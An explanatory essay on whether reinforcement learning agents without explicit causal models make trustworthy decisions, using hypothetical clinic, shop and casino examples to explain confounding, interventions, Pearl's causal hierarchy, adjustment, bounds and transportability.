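# Reinforcement learning without an explicit causal model: how good its decisions are and when they can be trusted

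## Background: learning from reward, causal models, and what a decision-grade choice requires

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward which action to take in which circumstances. Engineers have used it to play board and video games, control robots and tune large language models. They usually don't give the program an account of what causes what, and training does not require it to produce one. Researchers disagree about whether the program's choices can still be good enough to act on when a mistake would injure a patient or bankrupt a business. The disagreement is partly substantive and partly due to words that reinforcement learning and causal inference use differently.

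### Learning from reward

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses a simple version of a standard textbook example, managing a shop's stock. Each day a manager looks at the stock, decides whether to order more, and later counts the profit. If a program takes over the ordering, the program is the agent. The amount in stock is the state, ordering or not ordering is the action, and the day's profit is the reward. Customers, suppliers and prices make up the environment. The policy is the rule the agent uses to turn what it observes into an action. It might be as simple as "order when fewer than five cartons are left", though in current systems it is often a neural network that does not contain a written rule like this.

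The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over time. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) defines this as maximising an expected sum of rewards, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If γ = 0, only the next reward counts, but if γ = 0.99, a reward fifteen steps away keeps about 86% of its weight. An order that costs money tonight can therefore still be the best action.

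Q-learning, a widely used method, shows how trial and error improves a policy. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After every step it corrects that estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′, and η sets the size of the correction. Suppose the agent values "order when the shelf is empty" at 10. It orders, earns 6, and reaches a state whose best action it values at 8. With γ = 0.9, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state is 6 + 7.2 = 13.2, and with η = 0.1 the estimate moves from 10 to 10.32. Over thousands of such corrections the estimates can settle, and the policy is then to pick the action with the highest value. Murphy warns that the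 process can also diverge when a neural network replaces the table of values. In either case, the formula has no term for why the customers came.

An agent that always picks the action that looks best may never discover a better one, so it has to explore. A common method is to choose an action at random with a small probability. With two actions and a probability of 0.1, the agent takes the worse-looking action 5% of the time. In a shop this wastes some milk, but on a hospital ward it could mean giving a patient the treatment that currently looks worse.

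Q-learning is a model-free method, because the agent never trains a separate predictor of what the environment will do next. A model-based agent learns which state and reward tend to follow each action and then plans with those predictions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) includes such a model as the only optional item in a list that also includes the policy, the reward and the value function. Murphy notes that model-free methods may need a great many interactions before they find a good policy, and the survey *World Models* (2026) describes their policies as more closely tied to the reward used to train them. If the shop's owner decides to minimise waste instead of maximising profit, a model-based agent can keep its predictions about stock and plan again. A Q-learning agent has to learn new Q-values, because its old ones all estimate profit.

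Model-free agents can learn online or offline, and much of the argument over causal models depends on which they did. In online learning, the agent acts, sees what follows and updates its policy. The learning is still online if the agent stores its own experience and reuses it later. In offline learning, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it, the agent gets a fixed record of decisions that some other policy made and does not interact with the environment until training is over. For the shop, that record might be ten years of the manager's order book. Levine and colleagues argue that learning offline is useful because trial and error is expensive in robotics and education, and dangerous in driving and healthcare.

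### Causal graphs, interventions and confounders

Suppose the manager ordered extra stock before every town festival but never recorded the festivals in the order book. Large orders then go together with large sales, and a program that learns from the book may wrongly conclude that large orders bring customers in. The festival is a confounder, an unrecorded common cause of the action and the outcome.

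A causal graph shows this by drawing each variable as a point, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no loops. In the shop, one arrow runs from festival to order, another from festival to sales, and a third from order to sales, since the shop can sell only what it has in stock. Probabilities attached to the arrows complete the model. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to the value x from outside. It deletes every arrow into X, because the usual causes of X no longer decide its value, and leaves the other arrows in place. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) illustrates the difference with visits to the doctor. People who visit a doctor are often ill, so the probability of illness given a visit is high. Sending someone to the doctor does not make that person ill, so the probability of illness given do(visit) is the ordinary probability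 of illness.

Their sports example illustrates this with numbers. A hockey player and the opposing goalkeeper each have an independent 50% chance of being healthy. A player near the goal shoots only when healthy, and scores only when healthy and facing an unfit goalkeeper. A coach who records positions, shots and goals, but not injuries, will find that half of the close-range shots go in. If the coach then orders everyone near the goal to shoot, only a quarter of the shots will go in, because injured players, who never shot before, will now shoot and miss. In symbols, P(goal | shot) is 1/2 and P(goal | do(shot)) is 1/4. Recording more shots before the order would not help, because about half of them would still go in. Confounding can even reverse a ranking, as in a clinic example from Bareinboim and colleagues in which patients' unrecorded age makes the worse treatment look better.

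### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) sorts questions about the world into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*. The lowest level, association, concerns what seeing one thing tells us about another. For example, sales records are enough to establish that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Questions at this level are written as P(y | x), the probability of y given that we observed x.

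The next level up is intervention, which covers questions such as what will happen to sales if the shop doubles its price. The answer is written P(y | do(x)). Records of past high prices do not settle the question, because the shop may have raised its prices for reasons that no longer hold. An experiment can answer it, and so can a causal model combined with suitable data.

The highest level is the counterfactual, which concerns a case that has already happened. Someone took an aspirin and the headache went away. Would it have gone away without the pill? Pearl writes such questions as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have occurred had X been x, given that in fact X was x′ and the outcome was y′. Even a perfect drug trial cannot by itself answer the question for this headache, because it measures how often aspirin works and nobody can rerun the same headache without the pill.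 Questions of blame are usually counterfactual too. Pearl's example is the "but for" test, which civil courts use to decide whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's act.

We can use information from one level of Pearl's hierarchy to answer questions at that level and below, but we need further assumptions to answer questions above it.

The term "model-free" has two meanings that are easily confused. Pearl complains that machine learning runs in a "statistical, or model-free mode", meaning that it fits patterns in data and stays at the level of association. In reinforcement learning, the term means only that the agent does not train a separate predictor of its environment. Such an agent may still act, and Pearl himself allows that a child learns the effects of interventions by playing with things, and that planning programs do so by trying the actions open to them. We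 therefore can't draw conclusions about reinforcement learning from an argument that switches between the two meanings without saying so.

### Explicit and implicit causal models

An explicit causal model is a graph with its probabilities, or a set of equations, that people can read. A domain expert may have built it, or an algorithm may have estimated it from data. Either way, a critic can dispute a specific arrow or equation.

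An implicit causal model is causal information that an investigator can work out from an agent's policy or internal activity although nobody wrote it down. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, define this precisely. They call a policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model when every causal question that can be answered from the model can also be answered from the policy. Much of the literature instead uses the term "world model", in several senses. In this reference it means anything that predicts the next state from the present state and an action. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, use a weaker definition. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network encodes the robot's position on a floor plan, in a form that a simple function can extract. This doesn't require the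 network to encode what would happen if the robot pushed a sofa. They leave the effects of actions for later work and describe a probabilistic causal model as a very strong meaning of the term.

"Model-free", then, describes how an agent was trained, and only examining the particular agent can settle whether it contains causal information. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They could read from its internal activity where it was going to push the boxes, and could steer the agent by altering that activity. But a model-free agent may also lack this information. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, point out that an agent trained on a single goal may have values that fit several different environments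 equally well.

### What makes a choice decision-grade

"Decision-grade" has no standard technical definition. Here it means a choice that passes three tests.

A decision-grade choice must be good when someone acts on it. The usual measure is regret, the amount by which a policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible policy's. Agreement with past records doesn't show that regret is low. The reward also has to measure what people want, because a policy can have no regret under a reward that doesn't. Murphy describes a football-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

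A decision-grade choice must also stay good under stated changes. A distribution shift is a difference between the training conditions and the present ones. For the shop, this could be a supplier who starts delivering two days late. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment with effects of its own. The doctor cannot relearn the job by making random decisions and watching what happens. The changes must be specified because no manager or doctor copes with every possible change, and nobody can test a general claim of robustness.

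People who neither built the agent nor profit from it must also be able to check the grounds for a decision-grade choice: what it depended on, and whether those things are true. An explicit causal model helps them find out what the choice depended on, but it does not guarantee that they can find out whether those things are true. Pearl gives an example of a three-variable graph whose assumptions the recorded data could neither confirm nor refute.

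An agent can pass one of these tests and fail the others. The ordering program might earn good profits for a year and then lose money for months after the supplier changes, while nobody at the shop can say why it always doubled the order on Thursdays. Four positions compete over how far reinforcement learning without an explicit causal model can meet the tests:

- Learning from the consequences of one's own actions is enough, because an agent that chooses its actions and observes the results is already measuring causal effects.
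- Good decisions need an explicit causal model, because reward and experience alone cannot answer the questions that confounded records, changed conditions and hindsight raise.
- Agents that perform well across a wide enough range of conditions already contain a causal model, whether or not anyone wrote one down.
- These agents cannot justify what they do, and people should not rely on them for consequential decisions even if their choices usually turn out well.

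## The case that learning from one's own actions is enough

An agent that chooses its own actions and observes what follows is running experiments, which is how scientists usually measure causal effects. This is the best argument that such an agent doesn't need an explicit causal model. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) illustrates it with a light switch. Someone who only watches the switch and the light change together may wonder whether another person controls both. Someone who flips the switch at an arbitrary moment and sees the light come on an instant later can dismiss most of that doubt without a diagram of the wiring.

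### Records and trials in a clinic

A hypothetical clinic shows how much depends on who chose the actions. Half of its patients are severe cases and half are mild, but the clinic does not record which patients are which. Treatment raises the chance of recovery from 0.3 to 0.5 in severe cases and from 0.8 to 0.9 in mild ones. Doctors can see how ill each patient is, and treat 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones.

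Out of 1,000 patients, the doctors treat 450 severe cases, of whom 225 recover, and 50 mild cases, of whom 45 recover. The recovery rate with treatment is therefore 270 in 500, or 0.54. The untreated patients are 50 severe cases, of whom 15 recover, and 450 mild cases, of whom 360 recover, so their recovery rate is 375 in 500, or 0.75. A program that learned from these records would estimate that treatment lowers the chance of recovery, and would stop treating patients. The overall recovery rate would then fall from 0.645 under the doctors to 0.55.

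Now suppose an agent that cannot see severity either takes over and treats patients at random. About half the patients in each group are severe cases, so the recovery rate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70 among treated patients and 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55 among untreated ones. The agent correctly finds that treatment helps. It doesn't need to learn that severity exists, because severity had no influence on whom it treated. Someone with only the records would need causal assumptions to correct the comparison they give, or even to bound its error.

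The mistake is hard to notice even after someone has acted on it. In Schulte and Poupart's talk *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning*, the disappointed hockey coach decides that his players must be worse than the team he had been watching. Managers who expected 75% of patients to recover but saw 55% might blame the nurses.

### Why an agent's own trials escape confounding

Schulte and Poupart (2024) turn this intuition into a theorem. They start from the fact that rewards and next states come after the action, so they cannot have caused it. The log has to be fine-grained enough to show this order. For example, braking switches on a car's own brake light, and if the log puts both in the same time step, a program may treat the light as a reason to brake. Given the correct order, only a confounder can make the observed probability of an outcome differ from the probability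 that the action would produce.

They then prove a lemma. If x includes the values of all the direct causes of the action, then

P(y | x, do(a)) = P(y | x, a)

The proof uses the fact that, in a causal graph, the probability of any full set of values is a product with one factor for each variable, the probability of its value given its direct causes. Intervening on the action deletes the action's own factor. Observing the action leaves that factor in, but x fixes the action's causes, so the factor is the same in every case that matches x and cancels when we divide P(y, x, a) by P(x, a) to get the conditional probability. In the clinic's records it does not cancel, because it is 0.9 for severe cases and 0.1 for mild ones, and nobody recorded which cases were severe. For the agent that treats at random, the factor is 0.5 for everyone, so it cancels.

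The cancellation works only if the factor is above zero. An agent that never takes an action in some situation has no data on what the action does there. The player in the hockey example never shoots when injured, so even a complete record of the player's own games, including injuries, contains no shots taken while injured. The argument from experiments therefore holds only for an agent that explores.

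Schulte and Poupart call a learning problem observation-equivalent when the policy that generated the data and the policy being learned use the same observations. An online learner meets this condition automatically because its inputs caused its actions, even if it sometimes acts at random or learns from experience stored by earlier versions of its policy. If it also acts on what it remembers, that memory is one of the causes and must be included in x. When the condition holds, the agent has the right probabilities for the next reward and the next state, so its Q-values are also estimates of causal effects. These probabilities are not enough to answer hindsight questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

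Schulte and Poupart's 2025 revision of the same paper, *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, loosens the condition slightly. The learner must be able to execute the policy that generated the data, so it may see more than the original decision-maker saw, but not less. Under this condition, the common settings divide as follows.

| Setting | Example | Can the learner read the action's effect directly from the data? |
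|---|---|---|
| Online learning | An agent learns a video game from its own moves | Yes |
| On-policy learning, where the policy under evaluation also produced the data | An agent estimates its current policy's value from that policy's own games | Yes |
| Offline learning with nothing hidden | The Go program AlphaGo, in its first phase of training, learns from masters' games | Yes |
| Offline learning where the decision-maker saw more | A driving program learns from drone footage that does not show the tail lights drivers braked for | Not reliably |
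| Imitation of a better-informed demonstrator | A program without access to severity copies the clinic's doctors | Not reliably |

Briglia observes in *Causal Learning and Reasoning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning has succeeded mainly under the conditions in the first three rows, and that its policies become brittle elsewhere, especially when several agents interact. Briglia offers this as motivation for a doctoral project, not as an experimental finding, but it fits the theorem.

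One objection is that an agent may not know what causes its own actions. A gambler, for example, may not notice that drink is pushing him towards risky bets. Schulte and Poupart reply that a computer program is different, because its interface defines its inputs and therefore the causes of its outputs. Lange and Kording consider the related worry that the environment has a hidden influence on the agent's choices. They accept that the worry is mathematically sound but think it reasonable to assume that such environments are rare.

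These replies are convincing about the program, but in a real clinic the program seldom makes the decisions alone. Suppose the agent still chooses at random, but doctors step in and treat every severe case. If the agent learns from the treatment each patient received, the recovery rates will be 0.63 with treatment and 0.80 without, and it will wrongly rank treatment as the worse option. If it learns from its own original choices, whether or not the doctors overrode them, the rates will be 0.70 and 0.65, which ranks the options correctly but understates the benefit of treatment. So "learning from one's own actions" has to mean learning from actions that nobody else altered for reasons the agent can't observe, and engineers have to check this for the whole system.

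### Agents that learn how to experiment

The lemma concerns actions that the agent has already tried. Working out an unfamiliar system from a few well-chosen trials is harder. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested whether model-free training could produce this ability without a method designed around causal graphs. They trained a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps, on many short problems that each had a different causal structure. Then they froze its weights, so that it could solve a new problem only by using what it had seen within that problem.

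Each problem had five variables joined by a random causal graph. One variable was always hidden, so that it could act as a confounder. In each of four steps, the agent picked a visible variable, the environment set it to +5, and the agent saw the values of the other visible variables. In the quiz that followed, the environment set one visible variable to −5 and told the agent which one. The agent then picked a variable and received its value as the reward. Picking at random earns −1.25 on average, because one of the four visible variables is at −5 and the others average zero. Avoiding that variable raises the average to 0. To do consistently better, the agent has to know which variables depend on the one at −5, and in which direction.

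Correlations can mislead a player in this quiz. If A pushes B down, a low B usually goes with a high A, so a player who relied on correlation would pick A whenever B stood at −5. But the environment set B to −5, and A is still around zero. Dasgupta and colleagues compared their agents with a player that knew every correlation exactly and used nothing else. In a version of the task without interventions, an agent could choose a variable and see a case in which it happened to equal +5. This agent earned significantly more reward than the correlation player (p = 6 × 10⁻⁵). It did better only when the variable at −5 had a cause in the graph, which is exactly when correlation misleads.

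The agent that could set variables, and not just observe them, had a further advantage on problems where a hidden confounder affected the variable at −5 (p = 10⁻⁵). Across all problems, its lead was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). Agents that chose their own trials also beat agents whose trials were random, so training had taught them which experiments were worth doing. To check the role of memory, the researchers ran two standard Q-learning agents that could not remember earlier steps. One scored −1.247, which amounts to guessing, and the other scored 0.080, which amounts to avoiding the −5 variable.

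The 408 test graphs were new to the agents, and none was a relabelled version of a training graph. This is good evidence that an agent can learn to experiment and use the results without being given a causal model or a method of causal inference. It is weaker evidence that agents could do this in real settings, because the researchers generated every training problem from the same family of causal graphs as the tests, and allowed four trials because four are enough to work out such a graph when there is no noise. Versions with six variables or non-linear effects gave a similar pattern, but a clinic has far more than six variables, and there is no set of practice clinics to train an agent on.

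Later work suggests that an agent may not have to act during training, provided it can act afterwards. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents only to copy an expert. The expert first set each of five variables in turn to see its effect, then used the results to raise a target variable. In the tests, variable D was the strongest influence on variable E, although it had never affected E in the training examples, even indirectly. The agents experimented, found the new link and earned close to the best possible reward. Their choices agreed with the expert's strategy more often than with any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had given the target its highest value.

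In a second task with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the agents learned to test only those five, including combinations that had never appeared in training. The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. The model had to change objects and observe the results to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. After four worked examples in which the answer was always one of the same two features, it could solve cases where the answer was the third, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

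Lampinen and colleagues say these results qualify Pearl's argument that a system which only fits recorded data stays at the level of association. They point out that experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental for someone who only reads the paper. They are right about records of experiments, but the clinic's records contain doctors' judgements, and copying those would not turn them into trial data. The method also depends on agents being able to intervene after training, and agents that could only observe the new system did not succeed. Lampinen and colleagues expect actively trained agents to be more robust in general, and they cite an earlier test by Kosoy and colleagues in which imitation did poorly at a causal learning task.

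### Acting well without a model of the world

Dasgupta's network may have formed an implicit causal model of each problem while working on it. A more radical view is that much intelligent behaviour needs no internal model at all. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991) described mobile robots that ran unsupervised in ordinary offices. He gave the robots many parallel processes that each independently connected perception to action, rather than the conventional central model of the office to plan with. Brooks argued that when designers build intelligence up step by step in this way, "reliance on representation disappears".

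The University at Buffalo's notes on Brooks give the slogan for this approach as "Use the world as its own model". A robot that keeps looking where the chair is doesn't need to store the chair's position, which would be wrong as soon as someone moved the chair. An objection in the same notes is that memory, reasoning and taking advice all require concepts, and therefore representations. Brooks's claim in *Intelligence without Representation* was narrower than the title suggests. It concerned "the bulkiest parts of intelligent systems" and may leave room for representation in language or problem solving. A later historical study with the same title quotes Brooks's remark that people often criticised his paper for advocating no representation whatsoever.

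What Brooks's robots show about consequential decisions depends as much on the offices they worked in as on the robots themselves. A robot that drifts towards a wall can look again and turn without harm, but a doctor has to choose a treatment before seeing whether the patient recovers. Brooks also designed the robots' behaviours instead of training them from reward, so the engineer supplied some of the knowledge that a model would have held.

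Lange and Kording defend a more moderate view. They call model-free reinforcement learning a prime example of how adaptive behaviour can emerge without an explicit internal model, and they note that many organisms thrive with little ability to form one. Humans benefit from models because they are generalists who have to plan in unfamiliar situations. Even then, an approximate model is often enough. The ideal gas law, for example, predicts how a gas responds to compression or heating without describing individual molecules. In their account, a model is valuable because it guides action, and the easier it is to use, the more inaccuracy one can tolerate. If this is right, an agent can most easily do without a model when it repeats one task many times, gets prompt feedback, and works in surroundings that change little.

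### Trials that are dangerous, slow or impossible

The agent in the clinic learns the treatment's effect by leaving half of its patients untreated. For every hundred untreated patients, about 15 fewer recover than would have with treatment. Ending the experiment early risks a wrong conclusion. With 20 patients in each group, the untreated group would do better by chance about one time in eight, compared with about one time in a hundred with 100 patients in each group. An agent that shifts patients to the better-looking option as results arrive will do less harm, but it cannot avoid harm altogether. Medical researchers accept such harm when nobody knows which treatment is better, but they would not let an agent give patients an overdose to learn its effects.

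People often avoid such trials by reasoning from causes. In Lange and Kording's example, someone who knows that fire burns and that a stove works by getting hot doesn't have to touch one to learn that it's dangerous. A model-free agent might also avoid the stove if its network generalises from fires to stoves, but its training doesn't guarantee that it will, and testing whether it does would risk a burn.

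Trials can also take too long. Ten yes-or-no decisions in a row allow 1,024 different plans, and if each outcome takes five years to arrive, an agent can try only a few. Q-learning doesn't have to test every plan separately, because it applies what it learns about one step to others, but it still needs a lot of experience. Schulte and Poupart accept that an explicit causal model can help here, even though the agent's data are free of confounding. A causal graph can show which observations are irrelevant to a decision. For example, a driver deciding whether to brake can ignore the car's own brake light. They cite earlier proofs that dropping irrelevant variables tightens the bounds on an agent's regret. An agent without a causal model would still learn the right decisions eventually, but it may not learn them in time.

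Some trials can't be run, such as having a central bank set interest rates at random for a century to measure the effects. An agent advising the bank would have to learn from records of what past officials did, and those officials acted on information that isn't in the records. Model-based agents that learn offline can perform badly even when the model's predictions are accurate, and Lin, Ding and colleagues, in *BECAUSE*, trace this mainly to confounders in the data. The argument from experiments doesn't apply in these cases, because the agent hasn't run any.

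### What a simulator brings with it

Engineers often avoid all these problems by training the agent in a simulator, where accidents do no harm and a year can be simulated in minutes. The agent's trials measure causal effects, but only those in the simulator. Suppose the clinic builds a simulator from its own records. Simulated patients recover 54% of the time when the agent treats them and 75% of the time when it doesn't. The agent meets every condition of Schulte and Poupart's lemma, and if it explores for a million simulated patients, it will learn with great confidence to treat nobody.

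How far an agent trained in a simulator can be trusted depends on where the simulator's rules come from. A Go simulator uses the actual rules of Go, so the simulated game is the same as the real one. A robot simulator uses independently tested laws of mechanics, along with some guesses about friction and wear. To simulate patients, someone has to specify how the severity of an illness affects both the doctors' choices and the chance of recovery, and that specification is an explicit causal model. An agent trained on those patients is still model-free, but its choices can be no more reliable than the causal model, so anyone checking the choices must also check the model.

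## The case for an explicit causal model

The clinic's simulator misled the agent because its builders had only records of what doctors had chosen to do. Pearl, Bareinboim and their colleagues argue that such records almost never determine what a different choice would achieve, and that more data, memory and computing power will not change this. They argue that someone has to add causal knowledge, preferably as a graph that other people can inspect. In the current statement of this view, Bareinboim and colleagues call causal knowledge "indispensable" for learning the best policy in an unknown environment.

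They use the term "causal knowledge" broadly, though. It can mean a set of assumptions about what causes what, or just knowing whether the data came from the agent's own actions or from watching somebody else act. For an online learner that chooses between two treatments and counts recoveries, they list no assumptions about causal structure. This agrees with Schulte and Poupart's theorem, so the two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. An agent needs a graph mainly when it learns from other people's choices, or when somebody wants to use its results in a different place.

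### Two clinics with the same records

In the clinic, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 55% to 70%, but doctors mostly treat severe cases and nobody records severity. The records therefore show that 54% of treated patients recovered and 75% of untreated ones. A second clinic could produce identical records if its doctors tossed a coin to decide whom to treat and the treatment did harm, with 54% of patients recovering with it and 75% without it. The best policy is to treat everyone in the first clinic and no one in the second. Even with a billion patients' records from one of these clinics, a program could not work out which clinic they came from.

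Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general version of this for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. If a hidden cause may affect both actions and outcomes, then for every such environment there is another that would produce the same records but respond differently to interventions. Their example is a shop whose manager makes unrecorded errors that affect both orders and profits. In the records, the shop makes a profit on 10% of days, whatever the stock and whatever the manager ordered. A program that plans from these records would therefore rate all policies equally, even though the best one would make a profit on 82% of days.

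These are instances of the causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and three other researchers proved. The theorem is about structural causal models, which consist of variables, an equation that gives each variable's value from its causes, and a probability distribution over unrecorded influences. A complete model is enough to answer questions at all three of Pearl's levels, namely association, intervention and counterfactual. The theorem shows that data from only one level are almost never enough to answer every question at the next level up. "Almost never" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being one of them.

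Interventional data likewise do not determine the answers to counterfactual questions. Suppose the clinic runs a perfect trial and finds recovery rates of 0.70 with treatment and 0.55 without. The treatment could have produced these rates by saving 15 patients in every hundred and harming nobody, or by saving 45 and harming 30 who would have recovered without it. A manager choosing one policy for all patients can ignore the difference, but it might matter to a regulator, and it would matter to the family of a patient who died after treatment.

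Despite the theorem, one can still answer a particular question with the help of an assumption. The theorem also gives no reason to distrust what an online learner finds out about its own actions, since those findings are already at the level of intervention. In a December 2024 version of their introduction, Bareinboim and colleagues list reinforcement learning as the typical machine-learning method of that level.

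### Correcting the records

If the clinic does record severity, nobody needs a trial. An analyst can compare treated and untreated patients within each severity group, then average the groups according to their share of all patients:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over the values of z

Here y is recovery, x is the treatment decision and z is severity. In the records, the recovery rate for severe cases is 0.5 with treatment and 0.3 without, and for mild cases it is 0.9 with treatment and 0.8 without. Each group is half of all patients, so the average recovery rates are 0.70 with treatment and 0.55 without. The randomising agent found the same figures, but the analyst got them without withholding treatment from anyone. The raw comparison went wrong because it weighted the groups by their share of treated patients, nine-tenths of whom were severe cases.

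This method, called adjustment, works only if the graph behind it is right. Suppose a nurse filled in the severity column a week after treatment instead of on arrival. Every number in the spreadsheet would be the same, but the column would now show that 90% of treated patients were severely ill a week later, compared with 10% of untreated ones. If the treatment made them worse, and nothing hidden influenced who received it, then the raw comparison of 0.54 with 0.75 is correct and the clinic should stop treating people. The simplest argument for an explicit model is that a program that fits patterns to the spreadsheet cannot tell these two cases apart, because that requires knowing when the nurse filled in the column.

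The analyst needs the effect of treatment to be identifiable. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines a causal quantity as identifiable, given some assumptions and data, if it has the same value in every model that satisfies the assumptions and produces the data. The effect of treatment is identifiable if severity is recorded and the graph makes it the only common cause of treatment and recovery. When severity isn't recorded, the effect can't be identified, because it differs between the two clinics even though their records are the same.

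### What the records can still rule out

An analyst without the severity column can at least put limits on the answer. Of 1,000 patients, 500 received treatment and 270 of those recovered. Nobody knows how the other 500 would have done with treatment. If none of them would have recovered, the overall rate with treatment would be 270 in 1,000, and if all of them would have, it would be 770 in 1,000. So recovery with treatment lies between 0.27 and 0.77. The same reasoning puts recovery without treatment between 0.375 and 0.875. In symbols:

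P(y, x) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(y, x) + 1 − P(x)

This assumes only that each patient would have had a definite outcome under either option, and that the record shows the outcome for the option the doctor chose.

The two ranges overlap, so the clinic cannot decide from them. Different records would not have helped, because with two options and a yes-or-no outcome, the range for the difference between the options always includes zero. A better-informed analyst can narrow the ranges by assuming more. If the treatment never harms anyone, then the 375 untreated patients who recovered would have recovered with treatment too. The recovery rate with treatment is then at least 0.645, and the rate without it is at most 0.645. This settles the question in favour of treatment, but only because the assumption already rules out treatment being worse.

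Bounds are more useful for ruling options out. If a trial of another drug found a recovery rate of 0.80, that drug is better than a treatment whose rate cannot exceed 0.77, and the clinic need not test the worse one on any patients. Bareinboim and colleagues study how an agent can take what is reliable from confounded records and then experiment only where it has to. Ignoring the records would make the agent learn the same thing more slowly and give more patients the worse treatment, while trusting them would make it start with the wrong treatment.

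### When an inclination carries information

Online learning avoids these difficulties but can still miss a better policy. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl showed how in 2015 with a problem they called a bandit with unobserved confounders. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among options without knowing their average payoffs.

Their example is a casino with two machines. The machine a gambler feels like playing depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines are flashing together. The casino has noticed this and adjusts the payouts accordingly. Suppose the four situations below are equally common. The last two columns give the chance of winning.

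| Situation | Gambler is inclined to play | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights off | A | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober, lights flashing | B | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk, lights off | B | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk, lights flashing | A | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. An inspector who assigns gamblers to machines at random finds that each machine pays out 30% of the time. A standard bandit algorithm that explores at random reaches the same estimate, which is correct for the average effect of playing each machine. But a gambler who notices which machine they are inclined to play, and then plays the other one, wins 45% of the time. The algorithm's regret is measured against the best single machine, so it has no regret even though it wins only two-thirds as often as it could.

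The agent can correct for this by noting its inclination just before acting, treating it as another observation, and experimenting separately for each inclination. This answers a counterfactual question, such as how gamblers who were about to play A would do if they played B instead. The agent can measure the answer because it records its intention before acting. Bareinboim and colleagues base a class of policies on intended actions in this way.

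The example matters little for a computer program acting alone, because the program's "inclination" contains no information beyond its known inputs. It matters when an agent replaces or advises people who can see something it can't. Suppose the clinic has only enough doses for half its patients. An agent that cannot see severity and gives out the doses at random achieves a recovery rate of 0.625. The doctors it replaced achieved 0.645 with the same number of doses, because they gave most of them to severely ill patients, who benefit more. If the agent asks the doctors whom they would have treated and treats those patients, the recovery rate returns to 0.645.

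An engineer could discover this by combining the trial with the old records, though neither is enough alone. In the trial, 55% of untreated patients recovered. The doctors would have left half of all patients untreated, and the records show that 75% of that half recover without treatment. The half the doctors would have treated must therefore have a 35% recovery rate without treatment, since the average of 75% and 35% is 55%. The records show that 54% of them recover with treatment, so treatment raises their recovery rate by 19 percentage points. The same arithmetic gives a gain of 11 points for the patients they would have left untreated.

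So online learning is not completely safe from confounding. An online learner gets the average effects of its actions right, but it may not find the best available policy if what a person is inclined to do carries information that the learner's inputs lack. Adding that inclination as an input fixes the problem without a causal graph, although it took a causal analysis to identify the missing input.

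### Carrying a result to a new setting

A trial in one clinic measures effects in that clinic. Transportability is the study of when researchers can use such a result elsewhere and how they have to correct it. They draw the causal graph and mark each variable whose mechanism (the way its causes produce it) may differ between the two places. What they can carry over depends on which variables are marked. The table applies this method to a second clinic that differs from the first in one respect.

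| What differs in the second clinic | What researchers may carry over | Recovery there with and without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| How doctors choose whom to treat | The trial result as it stands | 0.70 and 0.55 |
| The share of severe cases, now 80% | The results within each severity group, averaged with the new shares | 0.58 and 0.40 |
| How patients respond to the treatment | Not the effect of treatment | Unknown without new data or further assumptions |

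The calculation for the clinic with more severe cases is the adjustment formula with one change. The effects within each group still come from the old clinic, but the shares of the groups come from the new one. With treatment, the result is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. This requires counting the severe cases in the new clinic, but not running a trial or treating any patients there.

A model-free agent that learned to treat everyone in the first clinic would be right in this one too, but only by luck. Suppose the treatment is expensive and worth giving only if it saves at least 12 patients in a hundred. In a clinic where only 10% of patients are severe cases, it saves 11 in a hundred, so the right policy is to stop giving it. We can work this out in advance from the graph and a count of severe cases. Without them, the agent would have to run new trials to learn that it should stop, and it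 would never learn this if it kept treating everyone.

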